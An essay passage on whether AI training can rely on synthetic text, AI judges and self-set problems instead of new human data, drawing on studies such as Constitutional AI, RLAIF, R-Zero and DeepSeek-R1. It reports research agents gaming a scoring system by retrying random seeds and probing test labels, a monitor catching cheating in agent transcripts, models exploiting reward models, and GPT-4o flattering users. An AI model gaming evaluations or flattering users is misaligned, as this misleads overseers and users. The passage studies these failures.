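Less of the human text remains when a model writes textbooks or exercises from seed material. In the Meta study *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues picked keywords at random from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters about them. The keywords kept the topics varied, but the model had to supply the content from memory. Other methods use whole documents as seeds. SynthLLM, from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), turns documents from pre-training collections into mathematics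 problems. In Meta's *Autodata*, an agent reads computer science papers and writes questions about them, each with an answer and a rubric. It keeps a question only if a large model does clearly better on it than a small one. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,117 questions. The small model averaged 44% on them and the large one 78%, whereas the two had been less than two points apart on questions written in a single attempt. Meta used the questions for reinforcement learning, not pre-training, but the method still depends on human material because the agent needs the papers to write its questions. Meta also doubts that people should be taken out of the process completely.

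In the fourth method, a small model trains on the output of a large one that learned from human text, and may never see a human sentence itself. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if the data comes from a stable source, one that doesn't drift from generation to generation. A fixed large model trained on human text would be such a source. This method works well for catching up with a better model, but a developer that already has the best model available has no better one to learn from.

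### Mixtures against purely synthetic text

Kang and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of human and synthetic text, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. The three kinds of synthetic text were textbooks, web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedia-like prose, and web pages rewritten as questions and answers. For the main comparison, they trained models on human text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. They then measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts unseen text, on a varied collection of English writing.

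Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text did much better than either alone. With larger amounts of data, the mixture needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as web text alone to reach the same loss.

Some of that gain may come from cleaning up the unfiltered web text, which a good filter could also have done. Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI platform Hugging Face, partly avoid this problem by starting from FineWeb-HQ, whose web pages had already passed a filter for educational quality. They had a small model rewrite these pages in four formats, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each, and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

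| Format of the rewritten text | FineWeb-HQ only | Rewritten text only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 11.82 | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 11.82 | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 11.82 | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 11.82 | 12.32 | 14.30 |

In all four formats, the rewritten text alone beat the human text it came from. A mixture of the two beat both by a wide margin in three formats. In the fourth, mathematics problems, the mixture led rewritten text alone by only 0.11, less than the variation between repeated runs (0.16 to 0.49). Tutorials give the clearest evidence that human and AI-made text are imperfect substitutes, since the mixture beat human text by about 2.5 points and rewritten text by 2.

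Models trained on the rewritten text did worst on everyday language and common sense. Those trained on text rewritten as tables scored nearly 19 points higher on a reading test than models trained on DCLM, the best human web collection in the study, but lower on a test that asks how an ordinary situation continues. A developer who looked only at the average score would miss this difference. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from training text that looks like the benchmark questions.

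Variety in the rewritten texts mattered more than neatness. Qwen 3, one of the models that did the rewriting, followed the instructions for all 1,000 mathematics problems in a sample, but 115 of its texts began with the same words. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of its texts, yet models learned more from them. Qwen 3's repetition looks like a mild, one-generation version of the loss of variety in the bell curve. A human editor checking the texts one at a time would probably still have preferred Qwen 3's.

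Larger generators didn't help much either. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one. Niklaus and colleagues found little gain beyond 1 billion, except with one complicated set of instructions. These results are discouraging for the idea that AI systems could replace human text with ever better text of their own, because they suggest that much of the value of a rephrased page comes from the original page. But they may only mean that rephrasing is easy, and that a stronger model would be worth using for harder material, such as a worked proof.

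The gains also call for caution because the models doing the rewriting had learned from far more text than the 21 billion tokens given to the models in the test. Some of that extra knowledge probably got into the rewritten pages, so the models in the test were partly learning from models trained on more text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) notes that when a model learns from a stronger one, purely synthetic text usually trains it more efficiently. A developer at the frontier can't count on having a stronger model to produce that text.

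### How much of the mixture should be synthetic

The studies differ widely on the best share of machine-written text. Kang and colleagues got the best results with about 30% rephrased text, and Niklaus and colleagues with 60% to 80%. *Continually self-improving AI* gives about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion.

Much of the difference between the first two studies' results probably comes from how they measured success. Loss on ordinary writing measures how well a model predicts human writing, so it favours training on human text, while question-answering benchmarks favour training on text that contains questions and answers. The human text in the two studies also differed in quality.

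The effect of model size is less clear. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, but *Continually self-improving AI* found that the larger of its two models did best with more. It tested that model with only 0, 125 billion and 250 billion synthetic tokens, and the largest amount gave the best result, so the best share could be higher still. These figures are not a sound basis for predicting the right mixture for a frontier model, which may have hundreds of times as many parameters.

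### Stretching the archive, freezing it and keeping it current

There is good evidence that developers can get more training value from stored human text. If the five-to-tenfold gain held for the largest models and training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would postpone the shortage by 1.8 to 2.6 years, from 2028 to about 2030. Rephrasing can also recover some of the pages that filters throw out. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages that had scored badly for educational quality and mixed them half and half with FineWeb-HQ. The mixture scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for FineWeb-HQ alone and 8.83 for the original low-scoring pages. Since Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers would discard most of the web, rephrasing could add a good deal to the usable stock.

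The evidence on doing without new human text altogether is less direct. The human part of the mixtures tested was stored web text, and nothing in the results suggests that it had to be recent. In the earlier substitution formula, the archive would keep $H$ close to 1 for general language and reasoning even if people stopped writing, and developers could still mix archived human text with synthetic text. The theory of kept data supports the same conclusion. But all these mixture experiments covered a single round of training, and the studies that followed many generations used tiny models. A developer that froze its human text in 2026 and trained five generations of large models on a growing amount of synthetic text might lose rare material without its average benchmark scores revealing the loss. The available results make a gradual loss of unusual cases more likely than a general collapse,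 though this is my guess and too uncertain for a forecast.

Rephrasing archived text does not add information about what happened after the archive ends. Suppose an appeal court decides in 2027, after the archive ends, that a common wording for liability caps is invalid. A model could rewrite every contract textbook in the archive a hundred times, and the rewrites would not include that ruling. If the model wrote a new textbook from memory, it would probably say that the wording was still safe, and a successor trained on that textbook would learn the mistake.

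The court's ruling exists only because judges made it, but other missing information doesn't have to come from people. A weather station, for example, can record a storm without anyone writing about it. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI systems will at some point have to learn from users' messages, their own observations or real-world experiments if they are to surpass human knowledge of the world. In AI research, agents can run an experiment and write up the result themselves, although teaching a model to use a newly invented technique may take more than a write-up.

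Keeping a model current takes a tiny fraction of the text that pre-training does. A long judgment might run to 30,000 tokens, and once a developer has it, a model can turn it into tutorials, exercises and sample contract clauses for training. A system that can search the web could also read the judgment when a client asks about liability caps, without any new training. Courts, newspapers and companies would go on publishing most of the text needed even if AI developers never paid anyone to write more.

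## Whether AI judges can replace human ratings

People compare answers from an unreleased model only if its developer asks them to, whereas courts publish their judgments whether or not an AI developer wants them. If AI judges couldn't compare answers well enough, developers would have to keep hiring people to do it for every new model. Whether an AI judge is good enough depends on how its mistakes affect the model trained on its ratings, which depends on how comparisons are turned into a score.

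### How comparisons become a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. To train the reward model, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, because only the differences between scores matter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that close calls are generally the most informative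 pairs, because the developer learns little from a choice that everyone would make the same way.

Suppose contract review A is better than review B by 1 point, so careful lawyers would choose it 73% of the time. If tired lawyers press the wrong button in 10% of cases, A's share falls to about 68%. The fitted difference shrinks from 1 to about 0.8, but A still ranks higher. The measured share could easily be off by five percentage points with 100 labels, but it will usually be within half a percentage point with 10,000. Random mistakes therefore make each label less informative, but a developer can make up for them by collecting more labels.

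Now suppose the raters make no random mistakes but all like long answers, and B is longer. If they give B 1.5 extra points for its length, the apparent difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A's share falls to 38%. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more certain that the worse review is better.

A hundred lawyers may share a bias, but they will usually have some different ones too, which partly cancel out. A single AI judge applies the same biases to every pair of answers it compares. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three that earlier research had found in AI judges: a preference for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for answers from models similar to the judge. The second is easy to reduce by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed, and averaging the results. The third is a harder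 problem for automated AI research, where the judge and the model it trains may well come from the same developer and have learned from much of the same data. If both have learned to accept an outdated liability clause, the judge's ratings won't correct the model.

### Written principles in place of labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, replaced one whole category of human labels with written instructions. The researchers began with a model trained on human ratings only to be helpful, so it would help someone break into a neighbour's wifi. They gave it provocative requests. The model answered each one, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

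That model then wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model picked the better one according to another randomly drawn principle. Under one principle, the judge chose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Training then continued as it would have with human labels. The judge supplied 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, about 57% of the total, while people still supplied the other 135,296, which were about helpfulness. People had also written 42,496 of the provocative requests.

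Crowdworkers who tested the results found the new model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. It also almost never dodged a question, which the human-trained model often did. But the comparison was a little unfair to human labels, because the people who produced them were told to pick the less harmful answer, which rewarded dodging, while the testers were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. A model trained on new human labels made under the testers' instructions might have done just as well. The practical advantage of principles is that a developer can change what it asks for by rewriting a sentence instead of buying new labels.

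In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared human and AI preference labels on two kinds of task, summarizing forum posts and helpful and harmless chat. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels that a large Google model gave to the same kind of data. They then used each reward model to train a small model, and human evaluators who hadn't taken part in the training ranked the outputs.

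| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to no feedback | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to no feedback | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI feedback was statistically significant. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with evaluators rating 88% of answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% when neither was used. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

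Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI feedback and saw no improvement over human feedback alone. This is what one would expect if human and AI labels were close substitutes. In pre-training, by contrast, a mixture of human and AI text usually works better than either alone. They thought that other ways of combining the feedback might still help. Most people can recognise a decent summary of a forum post, so the result may not carry over to contract review, where the judge has to know the law.

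Part of the gain could have come from a large model teaching a small one, and a developer at the frontier would have no larger model to use as the judge. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries, using a judge the same size as the model being trained. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the model before this training 68% of the time, only slightly less than with the large judge. So most of the benefit didn't depend on a larger judge.

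### Rubrics, joint labels and judges that learn

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback has spread from choosing between two answers to grading answers against rubrics. A rubric should reduce some of an AI judge's biases. For example, if the criterion is whether a contract review warns about automatic renewal, a bias toward long answers is less likely to affect the verdict.

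The model can still learn to write for the rubric. A review that lists forty possible risks will satisfy every criterion about spotting one, even though the client would find it unhelpful. The lawyer can add a criterion that penalizes irrelevant warnings, but only after she notices the problem. With a preference label, she could have chosen the shorter review without being able to say exactly why.

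Reward models are also still in use. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both people and AI judges to build the training data for a family of reward models. People labelled a "gold" set under strict rules. They could use search engines and ask a language model for help, but had to make the final decision themselves. AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set, and before each decision the system showed them similar examples from the gold set. The team then trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. The system looked for more pairs like the ones the model had got wrong and sent them for labelling. After eight rounds the team had about a million pairs.

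The next stage used no human labellers. The reward models from the first stage filtered tens of millions of public preference pairs, and AI judges relabelled doubtful ones. The final training set had 26 million pairs, so at most about 4% came from the first stage, and people had labelled only some of those.

One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that experiments removing parts of the method confirmed the importance of the human labels. A small amount of careful human work can therefore contribute a lot to a reward model, but this method did not eliminate the need for it.

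On the test built from real human preferences, the same model picked the answer people preferred 70.6% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o used as a judge. People disagree with one another about such pairs, so even a judge that perfectly predicted the average person's preference would score well below 100%.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to train a judge without human labels. Their system has a model that sets tasks, a model that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. Training the judge on its own verdicts would reinforce its mistakes, so it learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the answer expected to be better comes from the model trained to answer, and the other comes from the model trained only to set hard tasks. In others, the answer expected to be better is assembled from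 solutions to smaller parts of the task, and the other is written in a single attempt.

With a fixed judge, the system improved about as fast for three rounds as it did with a judge that kept learning, but then levelled off. With the learning judge, it was still improving after ten rounds. On open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, the average score rose from 9.6 before training to 16.4 with the fixed judge and 20.8 with the learning one, so training with the fixed judge produced about 60% of the full gain.

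The assumption about which answer in a pair was better was sometimes badly wrong. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the pairs. In the first round it preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time, so most of those labels trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. For the other kind of pair, Claude's agreement with the labels started at 88% and fell to about 66%, so the judge usually had fairly reliable labels from one kind of pair.

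The initial judge in *J-Zero*, Skywork-Reward-V2, was built using the work of human labellers, although the paper describes its method as learning from "zero data". In terms of the earlier cut-off test, the system needed stored human data but no new human data. The scores may overstate how much people would like the results, because AI judges also mark the three open-ended benchmarks. An improvement over ten rounds measured by new human raters would be much better evidence.

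### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

A cheaper way to use human ratings is to measure the AI judge's bias with them and subtract it. Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a few human labels into many AI labels doesn't generally remove the bias. Their method has the judge label the same pairs as people, measures how the two sets of labels differ, and uses that difference to correct the training on the larger AI-labelled set.

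The method was tested by training a small model to write positive film reviews. When every label was correct, the trained model beat the original model 96% of the time. The judge's labels were then given a 40% error rate, and the true labels were restored for a fifth of the pairs. Ordinary training on this mixture produced a model that won 84% of the time, while training with the method's correction raised that to 93%.

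The film-review result is encouraging, but it tests the easier problem of random errors. Xia and colleagues flipped labels at random, and more data can overcome such errors anyway. The "human" labels in this task also came from an AI model. The theory covers systematic bias, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles a judge's bias toward long answers.

How much the correction helps depends on how often the judge disagrees with people. Suppose people prefer the longer of two reviews 55% of the time, the judge prefers it 60% of the time, and the developer has far more AI labels than it needs. If the judge and people disagree on 10% of pairs, 1,000 pairs labelled by both are enough to estimate the human figure with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Human labels alone would need about 2,500 pairs to do as well. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, the corrected estimate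 is no more precise than one from the 1,000 human labels alone.

The Skywork model disagreed with real human preferences 29% of the time. It can still be useful, because training a model involves much more than estimating one average, and part of the disagreement is noise in the human labels. But the high rate suggests that simply subtracting the bias works best where judges already agree with people most of the time. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness in *ABC-Align*. They point out that such corrections become erratic when human labels are scarce, and their method adjusts the strength of the correction during training. It beat earlier methods of this kind in their experiments.

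### How training finds the judge's mistakes

A judge that is right on average can still be bad to train against, because picking the outputs it scores highest favours those it overrates. For example, a model might write 100 contract reviews whose true quality follows a bell curve. If the judge's errors average zero, are independent of quality and vary by the same amount as quality, the highest-scoring review will typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the judge will have overrated it by about as much. A perfect judge would typically have picked a review about 2.5 standard deviations above average.

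Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, and the model can end up writing kinds of answers that were not in the reward model's training data. Liu, Shi and Sun mention answers that become repetitive, far too long or exaggerated in style. These score well, but people dislike them. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became harsh with some users and told others, in stock phrases, that they were valued and cared for. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

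As a further defence, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. They can also average several reward models, which helps only if those models make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues instead had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. The judge couldn't go stale the way a reward model does, because it hadn't learned from a fixed set of old answers. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those of a model trained with a reward model, which was built using a judge of the same size.

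Chen and colleagues rank feedback signals by how hard they are to fool, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They find that systems have generally improved themselves further when the signal was harder to fool. This is a good reason to expect automated research to go faster in mathematics and code than in work that depends on taste.

Disagreement among experts causes a different problem, which more accurate labels won't solve. Suppose half the lawyers at a firm want reviews to recommend hard bargaining and half want them to protect the relationship with the supplier. Each group prefers its own kind of review by 2 points, so its members choose it 88% of the time. In the pooled labels, each kind wins half of the comparisons, so the fitted difference is 0. The reward model then gives the two kinds equal scores, although hardly anyone in the firm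 considers them equally good.

If 60% of all choices favour hard bargaining, the fitted reward difference is about 0.4, and training will push the model towards hard bargaining for every client. An AI judge has the same problem, and its consistent ratings may hide it. Liu, Shi and Sun say someone must first decide whether to target an average preference, a group's or an individual's. Developers can train separate reward models for different groups, but a judge can't determine from the labels which group a developer should serve.

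### When people reward flattery

Human ratings can go wrong on a large scale too. After an OpenAI update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

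The users who rated responses had the shared bias described at the start of this section, so millions more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have corrected it. The tests before release were also misleading. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the model anyway.

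AI judges would not necessarily have avoided the flattery in this case, though it is sometimes cited as an argument for them because they have no feelings to flatter. A judge trained on the same users' preferences would have learned to reward the same flattery. A judge with a written principle against it might have done better, if someone had thought to write one. The useful human signal came from a few experienced testers who had a vague sense of something the ratings had missed, a contribution that is hard to measure by counting labels.

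In a smaller example, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, probably because their instructions asked for harmlessness and an answer that says nothing is harmless. In both cases the developer asked people the wrong question, and they answered it as asked.

### Strong models with weak teachers

As AI systems improve, human raters may become less capable than the models they rate. Researchers study this problem with weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model, standing in for people, labels data to train a larger one. If the larger model could learn to do the task properly despite the small model's mistakes, developers would need fewer good labels.

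This was the problem in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Claude agents outdid two researchers. Anthropic published it in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to say which of two chat answers people had preferred. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

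$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The best possible score here is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. The two researchers achieved a PGR of 0.23, and the agents achieved 0.97. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the best possible score were 80%, the student would score 64.6% with the researchers' methods and 79.4% with the agents'. The researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The nine agents worked a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

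The agents had more time than the researchers, perhaps seven times as much if the researchers worked eight-hour days. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score highest. Others changed their guess on a single test question and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team caught and disqualified such entries.

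Better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't worked on. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, and it raised the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own preferences well enough.

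Several of the successful ideas depend on identifying when the teacher's labels are unreliable. One method estimated how often the teacher was wrong on each kind of example by comparing its labels with the student's predictions, and then revised the labels. This is encouraging for training on imperfect ratings, whether from people or from an AI judge.

But the agents could find these methods only because they had a score to improve, and that score depended on human work. The chat data came largely from collections of human preference labels. People also chose the problem and the two models, removed patterns that would have made the test easy, and gave each agent a vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, though they still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck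 in this kind of research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations.

Anthropic extended the approach in August 2026 to ten known failures, including flattery and deception. Agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured the results. The agents' methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from six safety researchers. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

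In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, while the released version closed 72%. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. This suggests that a developer with a good test for a known fault can correct it with very little new human data. However, OpenAI had no such test for flattery in April 2025, and Anthropic notes that some faults are too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a benchmark.

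### The work that stays with people

When an AI judge does the rating, people still have to decide what it should reward, write that down as principles or rubrics, and check that its ratings match what they wanted. Deciding what to reward takes little time, whether it counts as research or as a customer's instruction. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles, which would fit on a page or two. They chose them fairly casually for an experiment and thought that a wider group of people should write such principles in future. That could take much longer because people would disagree about what to include.

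Checking a judge takes more work. If a judge agrees with lawyers about 80% of the time, the developer needs about 1,540 comparisons to measure the true figure to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The next table compares this work with the other jobs, assuming that a principle takes four hours, a rubric takes an hour, comparing two contract reviews takes half an hour, and comparing two chat answers takes five minutes. The 402 rubrics match the number of requests in the *Autorubric* experiment, and the last row covers the labelling that Bai and colleagues left to people.

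| Job | Amount | 40-hour weeks for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing principles | 16 | 1.6 |
| Writing rubrics | 402 | 10 |
| Checking a judge in one subject | 1,540 comparisons | 19 |
| Labelling chat answers for helpfulness | 135,296 comparisons | 282 |

A developer that checked its judges in 50 subjects for each of four models a year would need about 308,000 comparisons. At half an hour each, that is full-time work for about 77 people. Having three experts rate every pair, to distinguish the judge's mistakes from ordinary disagreement, would raise the number to about 230. That is about an eighth of the 1,800 full-time contractors estimated earlier for a developer that buys a quarter of Mercor's work. All these numbers could be wrong by a factor of several, but checking the judges is still unlikely to take as much work as having people rate everything.

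A random check can also miss rare but serious errors. If a judge rewards dangerous advice in one answer out of 1,000, a sample of 1,540 has about a 79% chance of containing an example, and reviewers could easily mistake a single example for an ordinary slip. People who actively look for faults, like OpenAI's expert testers, may find more of them in far less time than random comparisons would. They are also harder to replace with another AI judge, which might miss the same errors as the first.

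If the developer uses the lawyers' comparisons to correct the judge, new human data enters training, even if the amount is tiny, whereas only recording that the judge has drifted from the lawyers' opinions adds none. The developer could keep their answers out of training by having its agents repair the judge without seeing them, but it would still need the lawyers to find out whether the repair had worked.

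## Whether models can learn from tasks they set and check themselves

A developer needs lawyers to check an AI judge of contract reviews because nothing else can determine which of two reviews is better. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules determined which moves were legal and who had won, so they provided a perfect check. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* that systems of this kind went on to surpass human players.

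Of the things language models do, mathematics and programming are the most like board games, because a program can check the answers. Tasks that models set themselves in these subjects are the strongest route to training without new human data. The main questions are how much a model can improve this way and how much human work remains in systems whose makers say they use none.

### Learning to reason without demonstrations

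*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a pre-trained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating demonstrations. Like MAI-Thinking-1, the model learned from a group of attempts at each question, in this case 16. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format.

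During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Nobody had shown the model how to reason, but as training went on, its attempts grew longer and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

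People still supplied the questions and their answers or test cases. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and covered the question set 1.6 times, which implies a set of roughly 200,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power, and much less on large-scale human annotation.

R1-Zero's reasoning, though, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions, because it had trained only on problems with checkable answers.

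For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of examples of conversational, more human-like reasoning. It added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning slightly worse but easier to read. It also trained the model on material unrelated to reasoning. Where no reliable automatic reward existed, people annotated data for the model to imitate. Two reward models then scored helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another DeepSeek model, rather than human raters, chose the better answer in each pair, though some of the requests came from users who had agreed to share them.

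| Test | R1-Zero | Early version trained on the conversational examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Chat answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The additions hardly changed the final mathematics score and lowered the science score, but they greatly improved how well the model followed instructions and answered ordinary requests. Human demonstrations seem to have been unnecessary for reasoning about checkable problems, but they were still needed, at least in 2025, to make the model useful to people. Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them if training went on longer.

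### How a model sets its own problems

*LongZero* (2026) describes two ways to cut the human contribution further. A developer can keep the questions but remove the answers, rewarding the model for agreeing with its own most common answer or for being confident. Or the developer can remove the questions too and have the model invent its own.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did the latter for mathematics, using two copies of a model that had only been pre-trained. The Challenger writes problems and the Solver tries to answer them. Suppose the problem is to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the Solver makes ten attempts. Five give the correct answer, 47 (33 + 20 − 6). Three give 53 because they count numbers like 15 twice, and the other two give something else.

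R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer as correct. Here that is 47, with a share of $p = 0.5$. The Challenger's reward is

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetition. A problem on which the Solver splits five to five therefore earns the maximum of 1. If all ten attempts had agreed, the reward would have been 0. This matches what the Solver can learn, since a five-to-five split teaches it a lot and ten identical results teach it nothing.

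A problem's repetition penalty is the share of the batch with wording similar to its own. If a fifth of the problems are worded similarly, each loses 0.2.

After training the Challenger, R-Zero has it write 8,000 problems and keeps those for which three to seven of the Solver's ten attempts give the same answer. The Solver then trains on these problems, scoring 1 when it matches the majority answer and 0 when it doesn't. The next round starts with the improved Solver.

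The danger is that the majority can be wrong. If five attempts had given 53 and three had given 47, the Challenger would have received the same reward, and the Solver would have learned to count numbers like 15 twice.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids this by using code. In one type of task, the model writes a short program and an input for it, then predicts the output. If the program adds the squares of the even numbers in a list, and the input is 1, 2, 3, 4, running it gives 20, whatever the model predicted. The reward for setting problems is also different. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sets out both rules, which give the following rewards before any penalty for repetition.

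| Attempts out of 10 that count as right | Challenger's reward in R-Zero | Problem-setter's reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | cannot happen | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for problems that are barely solvable. R-Zero can't safely do that because it can't tell a very hard problem from a meaningless one. Ten attempts at a meaningless problem may produce ten different answers, and R-Zero would still have to treat one of them as the most common.

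### What self-set problems achieved

The project page for *R-Zero* gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks after each round.

| Stage | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Solver trained on problems from an untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

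About 85% of the smaller model's gain came in the first round. Scores on general reasoning tests also rose, although all the problems were mathematical.

Huang and colleagues found that models of every size eventually got worse with this method, the smallest after one round and the 4-billion-parameter one after three. One likely reason, according to VentureBeat, is that the Solver's majority votes, which serve as its answer key, became less reliable as the Challenger's problems got harder. A stronger model judged 79% of the majority answers correct in the first round but only 63% in the third.

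In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds, and their 4-billion-parameter model finished 11.6 points below where it started.

They also measured a much smaller gain at the peak. On benchmarks with the same names, they scored the same untrained model at 46.2 and R-Zero's best round at 49.1, a gain of 2.9 points compared with 6.5 on the project page. Much of the difference comes from the score before training, which apparently depends on how researchers run the tests. Comparisons between methods within one paper are therefore more reliable than the headline gains.

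*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives a further example, a system that repeatedly trains on its own answers. One of its models improved its score from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, after which more training added little or lowered the score. Three rounds of improvement is far short of AI systems that keep improving their successors, so it is important to know why the gains stop.

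### Broken problems and disguised repeats

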